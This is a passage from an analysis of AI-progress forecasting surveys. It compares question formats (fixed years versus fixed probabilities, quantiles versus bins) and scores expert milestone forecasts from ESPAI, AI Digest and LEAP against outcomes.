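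Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats differently, using the S-score for quantiles and the ordinal Brier score for bins. The ordinal Brier score gives credit for probability placed in bins close to the right one. A binned score can't distinguish small errors from large ones within an open-ended bin. If the dollar ends at 98 rubles, somebody who expected 97 and somebody who expected 300 both get a perfect score for putting 100% on "greater than or equal to 95". A quantile score that depends on distance would penalize the person who expected 300 much more.

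The researchers found related problems with bins in their simulations. When a question turned out as expected, good and bad forecasters got similar scores. When it turned out unexpectedly, the only forecasters who could get a perfect score were poor ones who had given extreme probabilities and got lucky. Some of the advantage of quantiles therefore comes from how much information the answers and scores retain, which doesn't necessarily mean that people think better in quantiles.

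Confusion could explain another part of it. Someone who misreads the quantile question in the same way every time will get a terrible score every time, which raises the correlation between surveys. Scores would then depend on how well people understand the question as well as how well they forecast. This is a conjecture, but the quantile questions clearly confused some participants.

Han and Budescu avoid the problem of different scales by comparing a group's combined forecast with the individual forecasts in the same format and reporting the share of individuals it beats. The method works with any score, but it measures relative success. A combined forecast that beats 80% of people in one format and 70% in the other has gained more from averaging in the first, but may still be less accurate there.

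For a direct comparison, analysts could turn the answers from both formats into full curves and use a single rule, such as the ranked probability score that van Lenthe describes. If the event happens at time t, the penalty is

∫ F(x)² dx for x below t, plus ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx for x above t.

A forecaster who is certain the event will come in year 20 gets a penalty of 6 if it comes in year 26. One who gives equal chances to year 20 and year 32 gets a penalty of only 3, because their forecast allowed for a later date. The penalty is in years for both formats, but it depends on how the analyst draws the curve between the stated points and beyond them.

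Zhu and colleagues recommend quantiles especially for finding talented forecasters. An AI panel that asks many short-term questions could use quantiles to identify its most accurate members, then look at their forecasts for distant dates. ESPAI can't identify accurate forecasters from their HLMI dates, because there are no outcomes to score those dates against.

### Answers in an impossible order

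In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu and colleagues report that errors and signs of misunderstanding were more common with quantiles than with bins. A person's 75% point can't be lower than their 25% point, but some participants gave values that decreased, and others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve. Those participants may have thought they were describing how likely each outcome was.

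The design of the bins partly guarantees this. If nonnegative probabilities add up to 100%, their running total can't fall, so nobody can make an ordering error. ESPAI's fixed-year format allows these errors because it asks for the cumulative chance by each year, so a respondent can enter 40% for year 20 and 30% for year 40. The probability wheel is a closer match to ESPAI's choice because ordering errors were possible in both versions, and fixed values again produced fewer of them.

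Experts also make incoherent forecasts. A 2026 survey asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the US public about AI's effects on the economy. Participants forecast each quantity overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The three scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, so the overall forecast should lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. The organisers invited experts to revise answers that failed this check or any of several looser ones, then excluded answers in which the overall forecast still fell outside that range.

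| Group | Before the checks | Left for economic growth | Left for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

About one in ten experts were excluded from these forecasts even after a chance to correct mistakes. Far more of the public were excluded, but the organisers hadn't invited them to revise their answers, so skill doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups. The exclusions barely changed the results. For example, they lowered economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

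The survey asked for 10%, 50% and 90% points, but these checks used only the medians. They show that experts can lose track of how several forecasts fit together, but not how often experts put quantiles in the wrong order. ESPAI's organisers dropped nearly 8% of answers, which gives a rough idea of how often AI researchers make that mistake, though some of those answers were dropped only for being incomplete.

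Software could reject quantiles that decrease as the probability rises, or sort them into the right order. Sorting would be a mistake, because a backwards answer may mean that the person misread the question. Someone who gives an early year for 90% and a late year for 10% might be using the percentages to express how sure they are of each date. It would be safer to show the person what their answers imply and let them try again.

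### Why do fixed years give later dates for AI?

An obvious possible cause is respondents' tendency to divide probability equally. Three listed years divide the future into four periods, and a respondent with no opinion might give each period 25%. The cumulative chances by those years would then be 25%, 50% and 75%.

The 2023 medians rule this out as the cause of the gap. For HLMI and the full automation of labor (FAOL), the table compares the chances implied by the fixed-probability answers for the listed years with the chances the fixed-year group gave.

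| Event | Years ahead | Implied by fixed-probability answers | Equal shares | Fixed-year answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 | about 25% | 25% | 10% |
| HLMI | 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI | 40 | about 80% | 75% | 50% |
| FAOL | 50 | about 25% | 75% | 10% |

A pull towards equal shares, however strong, would leave each answer between the implied chance and the equal share, but all four fixed-year answers are lower than both. For HLMI, the pull would have had almost no effect, because the implied chances are already close to equal shares. For FAOL, it should have made the forecast much earlier, but the fixed-year forecast was later.

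The fixed-year group may really have expected later dates than the other group's answers imply, but that would make the equal-shares explanation weaker. If respondents' answers moved a quarter of the way from their beliefs toward equal shares, the HLMI answers of 10%, 30% and 50% would come from beliefs of about 5%, 23% and 42%. The pull toward equal shares would then have made the gap between the groups smaller. This calculation uses medians, so some individuals may still have spread their probability evenly, but they can't have caused the later dates.

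Anchoring on the listed years is harder to rule out. If respondents treat the middle year as a typical date, they should give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. That would match the fixed-probability answers and leave no gap. If they instead treat the last year as the date with a 50% chance, this fits the answer for HLMI (50% at 40 years) but not for FAOL (10% at 50 years). A looser possibility is that a list reaching far into the future makes people think in decades. This fits the narrower milestones, where the usual gap appeared in 2016 but not with the shorter list of 2019.

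The two surveys also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Eyting and Schmidt showed experimentally that preset values shift people's answers about other quantities. No AI survey seems to have randomly varied the listed years, so it remains a conjecture that those years anchor forecasts of AI dates.

Researchers may also be reluctant to state high probabilities. The fixed-probability format supplies the 90%, so respondents never have to claim that much certainty, but in the fixed-year format they have to type the number themselves. The dislike of extremes that Fujii and colleagues proposed could lower an 80% chance within 40 years towards 50%. But it should also have raised the lowest probabilities, and the chance of HLMI within 10 years instead fell from about 25% to 10%. AI researchers also don't always avoid high numbers, as their 85% for the history essay in 2019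 showed.

Reluctance to predict something as momentous as HLMI would fit better. Dividing the odds implied by the fixed-probability answers by three gives chances of 10%, 25% and 57%, fairly close to the 10%, 30% and 50% that the fixed-year group gave. This describes the gap but doesn't explain it. One possible cause, which nobody appears to have tested, is that asking "in how many years will there be a 90% chance?" seems to imply that such a year exists, while asking for the chance by a given year makes it easier to express doubt.

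The error could instead be in the fixed-probability answers. Fujii and colleagues asked about each percentage in two opposite forms, such as the share of Californians inside and outside Los Angeles County. The medians for the two forms should add up to 100%, but they fell short by about 8 points on average with fixed probabilities and about 4 with fixed values. In one case, the two medians were 51% and 32%, which add up to 83%. People who had to supply a value tended to make it too small. If forecasters do the same when they supply a number of years, their dates will be too early.

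Of these explanations, only this one has an experiment that found the right kind of difference between the formats, but the effect was small. A shortfall of 8 points across two answers is about 4 points each, or 46% instead of 50%, while the gap for HLMI is a factor of two. The error could be larger for years because they have no upper limit, but that is a guess. The explanation also predicts that fixed probabilities give earlier dates for every milestone, but they gave later dates for several of the 2019 milestones.

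Rounding probably makes the gap between the medians look neater than it is. If people used only 10, 20, 50 and 100, a true median of 34 years could appear as 20. But rounding moves some answers up and others down, so it shouldn't shift the whole group in one direction. The curves averaged over all respondents also show the same factor of two. People may also type 50% when they mean "I don't know". The published individual answers could show whether unusually many people gave exactly 50% for year 40, though some of them would have meant it.

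In the survey on subjective experience in AI, the two formats gave almost the same 50% date. A general reluctance to predict dramatic events, or a general tendency to name early years, should have produced a gap there too. A pull towards equal shares fits that survey somewhat better, since fixed dates raised the median chance for 2034 and lowered it for 2100 compared with the fixed-probability answers. The causes of the format effect may therefore differ between questions.

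A new survey could test several of these ideas. Organisers could ask some researchers about 5, 10 and 20 years ahead and others about 20, 40 and 80, then compare the 20-year answers. They could ask half of the fixed-year group for the chance that HLMI will exist by each year and the other half for the chance that it won't. If people are reluctant to state high probabilities, the two halves' answers for a distant year should add up to less than 100% when one of them ought to be high. Organisers could also ask some of the fixed-probability group for the 90% date first. If respondents start from a near date and adjust too little, reversing the order should move their forecasts later.

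## Have AI experts' ranges contained what happened?

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. In a survey about 2025, people's 80% ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time, far better than in most laboratory studies. The dates that machine-learning researchers gave for AI milestones in 2016 looked well calibrated, but those a similar group gave in 2022 looked much too late. Both sets of results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a few big advances decided many of the outcomes at once.

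### A Millennium Prize problem after three years

The 2023 ESPAI survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 27 years. In November 2026, three years after the survey, a proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

If the proof counts, it came 24 years before the 50% date, but this doesn't show that the forecast was too narrow. Grace and colleagues published the 25–75% ranges for single tasks only as bars on a graph, so the chance they implied for 2026 has to be estimated. If the chance of success is the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years means about an 8% chance within the first three. The HLMI forecast gives a similar figure: it reached 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, so a curve of the same shape that reached 50% after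 27 years would reach 10% after about four and a half.

An event with an 8% chance falls outside an 80% range. But the survey covered 39 tasks, and if every forecast were sound, AI should eventually achieve about four of them before their 10% dates. We should therefore expect some early achievements like this one, which was picked out because it is famous.

The survey's other mathematical and research tasks would help, but they are harder to grade.

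| Task | 50% chance, from 2023 | What the question required |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | within 10 years | Perform as well as the best human entrants |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 years | Meet the standards of a public reproducibility challenge, without more human input |
| Write a machine-learning paper | 19 years | Run the study and reach the quality of a leading conference, from a one-sentence question |
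| Publishable theorems | 22 years | Prove them "routinely and autonomously", and choose which theorems to prove |
| Long-unsolved problem | 27 years | Solve one from a list, without more human input |

AI has presumably passed the Putnam milestone, since the contest gives undergraduates problems with known solutions. Whether it has passed the three tasks in the middle depends on how words such as "routinely" are read and on how much help a system had. Nobody seems to have graded the whole 2023 list on one date, so the best evidence from ESPAI comes from its earlier surveys.

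### Counting only the milestones already reached

Suppose experts correctly forecast that each of 100 milestones has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, with the same chance every year. After three years, about 19 will have arrived, all before their 50% dates and about 10 before their 10% dates, which fall after a year and a half. Someone who grades only these 19 will conclude that the experts' dates were always too late, and that more than half of the outcomes fell outside their 80% ranges. The forecasts look wrong only because this grading leaves out the other 81 milestones, which include all the ones that will arrive late.

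This trap affects the best-known criticism of the 2022 survey. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the survey's 32 milestones. Nine had happened, all before the median expert's 50% date, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Alexander describes these eight as outside a 90% confidence interval, but the survey asked for 10% and 90% dates, which bound an 80% interval.

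The result is less damning than it sounds, because no other pattern was possible. The earliest 50% date on the list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. About a year after a survey, most 10% dates are still in the future, so almost anything that has already happened must fall outside the range.

### Scoring every milestone on one date

The remedy is to choose one date, read off each forecast's probability for that date, and compare these probabilities with the outcomes for all the milestones, including those AI had not reached by then.

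If each of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey had a 10% chance of arriving by the time of the grading, about three should have arrived. Nine did, including eight that the forecasts had given less than a 10% chance. If the milestones were independent and each had a 10% chance, eight or more would arrive by luck about once in 85 tries. The 2022 forecasts therefore still look too late, though nine arrivals against an expected three is a much less dramatic result than nine out of nine.

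AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey took place. It won at professional-level poker in 2019, and grouped unfamiliar images and wrote simple sorting programs in 2021. These three therefore weren't forecasting errors. Researchers who gave dates years ahead for them were wrong about the present, or thought they must have misunderstood the question. Of the other 29 milestones, five or six arrived before their 10% dates. If the forecasts were well calibrated, five or more would arrive that early by luck about one time in six, so this is weak evidence against them.

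The 2016 survey has had longer to come due. Alexander's grades give this result for the same 32 milestones:

| Median expert's 50% date in 2016 | Milestones | Reached by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 11 | 5 |
| After 2023 | 21 | 6 |

The experts' forecasts were well calibrated. About half of the milestones they had given at least an even chance had arrived, and fewer of the others had. The only outcome clearly outside the 10–90% range was a late one, as AI still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

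Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, applied the common-date method more formally, using a date in February 2023. The median forecasts gave 4 milestones less than a 10% chance of having happened by then, 20 a 10–49% chance, 7 a 50–89% chance, and 1 a chance of more than 90%. Levermore estimated that these chances added up to about 9 expected milestones, and judged that 10 had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

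Levermore also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where oᵢ is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 in the corrected version of the post. If every date had been 1.5 times as far away, the score would have been 0.26, and if every date had been 1.5 times as close, 0.29.

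The dates were therefore about right overall, but the score is less impressive as a test of knowledge. Somebody who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. The score may be unimpressive partly because Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90% instead of fitting a curve.

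These tests also provide little evidence about the width of individual experts' ranges, because they score median dates. If three experts give ranges of 1–3, 4–6 and 15–30 years for a milestone, and it is reached in year 5, that date falls inside the median range but outside two of the three experts' own ranges.

The difference in results between 2016 and 2022 is strange, because the questions and the kind of expert were the same. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. Between the surveys, the typical milestone's 50% date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had always given the same number of years, and would not have moved if they had kept to the same date without learning anything new. Forecasts made out of habit would look accurate while progress happened to match the usual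 number of years, but would be too late if progress then sped up.

### Was one format nearer the truth?

Levermore scored only fixed-probability answers. The earliest date in the 2016 survey's fixed-year questions was ten years ahead, in 2026, so those answers could not yet be scored in 2023. That date has now passed and both formats can be scored on it, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

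Fixed-probability questions give earlier dates, so they could easily score better than fixed-year questions because AI progressed quickly rather than because their forecasts were better calibrated. In the 2016 forecasts for a Top 40 song, experts gave a 50% chance within ten years with fixed probabilities and 28% with fixed years. If AI reached the milestone, the squared error is 0.25 for the fixed-probability answer and 0.52 for the fixed-year answer. If it didn't, the errors are 0.25 and 0.08. Over many milestones with these two forecasts, fixed probabilities have the lower average error if AI reaches more than 39% of them. It probably will in a decade of fast progress but won't in a slow one.

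The width of a range has to be judged separately from whether the range contained what happened. Suppose one format gives a range of 5 to 50 years for HLMI and the other doubles both ends, giving 10 to 100 years. Only the first range would contain HLMI if it arrived in year 7, and only the second would if it arrived in year 70. Neither result would show that one format makes people more aware of what they don't know.

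A fairer comparison would include areas where progress was slow. Levermore judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted in 2016, and game playing and robotics more slowly. A format that makes every date later would have made the robotics forecasts more accurate but the coding forecasts less so, while a format that improved calibration should help with both.

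### Ranges for 2025

The best count of individual ranges comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran about AI in 2025. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. The term "AI experts" fits them only loosely. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. The group also expected fast progress, with half predicting that HLMI would arrive by 2030.

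The date was fixed at the end of 2025. People gave a single forecast for each quantity and could add an 80% range.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
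| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Overall, about 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome. That is close to the 80% people were aiming for, and much higher than the 39% that students achieved when they gave 80% ranges for a single question. People underestimated revenue and cybersecurity scores but overestimated software scores and public concern, so they did not consistently expect change to come too late.

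These results call for caution because only a little over a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and those who chose to give one may have been more careful than the rest. The forecasts also looked only a year ahead, and forecasters could extrapolate from recent scores. The 906 ranges were checked against only seven outcomes, so a single outcome could change the overall result. If revenue had come in at $18 billion, most of the misses would probably have been hits.

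The FrontierMath forecasts are weak evidence that individual ranges were somewhat too narrow. The median forecast was almost exactly right, so an unusually high share of ranges should have contained the outcome, but nearly a quarter missed it. This is partly because some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was well below the eventual outcome before the announcement and slightly above it afterwards. The early forecasters' ranges didn't allow enough for a jump of this size.

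Bad starting figures can also make a range miss the outcome. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI doesn't think this explains the whole error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew about 4.8 times.

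People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). One year of benchmark scores is not yet enough to judge whose long-range dates are more reliable.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A better test is under way with people who are more clearly experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys (LEAP) of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Experts usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for an uncertain quantity in a stated year, and they give a probability for a yes-or-no event. They also explain their reasoning, in 92 words on average, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

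The quartiles make scoring simple, because half of all outcomes should fall between an expert's 25% and 75% points. They can't test the tails.

Murphy and colleagues also separate experts' own uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which ESPAI's published curves combine. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, their own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for 51%. Once enough questions have resolved, the institute could check whether the pooled distribution, the individual ones, or both were the right width. The first report, from November 2025, came too early for that, and LEAP doesn't seem to have published hit rates since.

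One LEAP question was resolved well before its deadline. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 14 months after the survey. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance in those first 14 months.

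The median forecast of 60% had a decent Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for an expert who said 30%. But the question asked whether the event would happen by 2040, so an expert who expected it in 2026 and one who expected it in 2039 could both have said 60%. We therefore can't tell from their answers how wide their forecasts for the date were.

Other LEAP outcomes may shift because the estimates behind them are revised. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance of at least 9%. The survey had shown experts a recent figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth from 2% would have said 37% if they had started from 4.1%. If the 2030 figure is 37%, that expert's range will miss it even though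 they judged the growth correctly.

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). It is still unclear how well accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over longer periods, and the institute hopes to learn more from questions that resolve in 2030 (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

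### Fifty milestones are not fifty tests

A hit rate is convincing when it is based on many independent events. AI milestones aren't independent, because the same models, computing power and research ideas affect most of them. According to Alexander, ChatGPT alone met five of the 2022 survey's milestones within three months of the survey's end, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years. Those five wrong forecasts may reflect a single error about how soon a good general chatbot would arrive.

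A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If n outcomes all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. Fifty milestones with a correlation of 0.1 are worth between eight and nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about three.

Suppose experts' 80% ranges contain only 30 of 50 outcomes, or 60%. If the outcomes were independent, chance would usually move this rate by about 6 percentage points, so a shortfall of 20 points would be strong evidence of overprecision. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, chance would usually move the rate by about 22 points, and the same shortfall would be very weak evidence. Nobody has measured the true correlation for AI milestones, and it probably differs between areas such as language tasks and robotics.

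The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously. All three ratings rose. If the three outcomes were independent, these forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of that happening. But one company made all three decisions about the same models, so three increases were considerably more likely than that.

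Testing forecasts over more years, rather than adding forecasters, solves the problem, particularly if AI progress is slow in some of those years. Asking about things that depend less on the newest AI model, such as public opinion or the price of electricity, also solves it.

### When is a task "feasible"?

ESPAI forecasts are also hard to score because the survey asks when tasks will be feasible, not when somebody will do them. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, which nobody can observe directly. Levermore therefore allowed a year's delay, scoring the 2016 survey on the chances experts had given for five and a half years, although six and a half had passed. The scoring counted only public achievements, so it may have missed what labs had done privately.

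The rule matters most for tasks that no lab cares about. If AI hasn't beaten the best Angry Birds players, that could be because it can't or because nobody with a large budget has tried. In the second case, the Angry Birds result, the one outcome clearly outside the experts' 2016 ranges, may not have been a miss.

Graders also disagree about which milestones AI had reached by 2023, and Alexander graded two of them differently within the same article. His table for the 2016 survey says AI could transcribe accented speech in noise and build a 3D scene from a video, while his table for the 2022 survey says it could do neither. The first table counts 11 milestones as reached and the second counts 9. Levermore counted 10. Since about 9 were expected, the researchers' forecasts look either slightly too late or accurate, depending on which count is used.

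The Riemann hypothesis raises the same issue. LEAP's question counts a proof if AI gave substantial help. ESPAI's requires AI to solve the problem without further human input. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* listed a 23% chance that Anthropic would solve one of the problems by December. The same proof could therefore confirm a forecast on one question, contradict a forecast on another and leave a third question unresolved.

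Levermore suggests asking experts what will have happened by a given date, which is easier to check than what will be feasible. That would settle more of the arguments about how to grade forecasts, but if a lab didn't attempt a task because it wasn't interested, that would count as slow progress.
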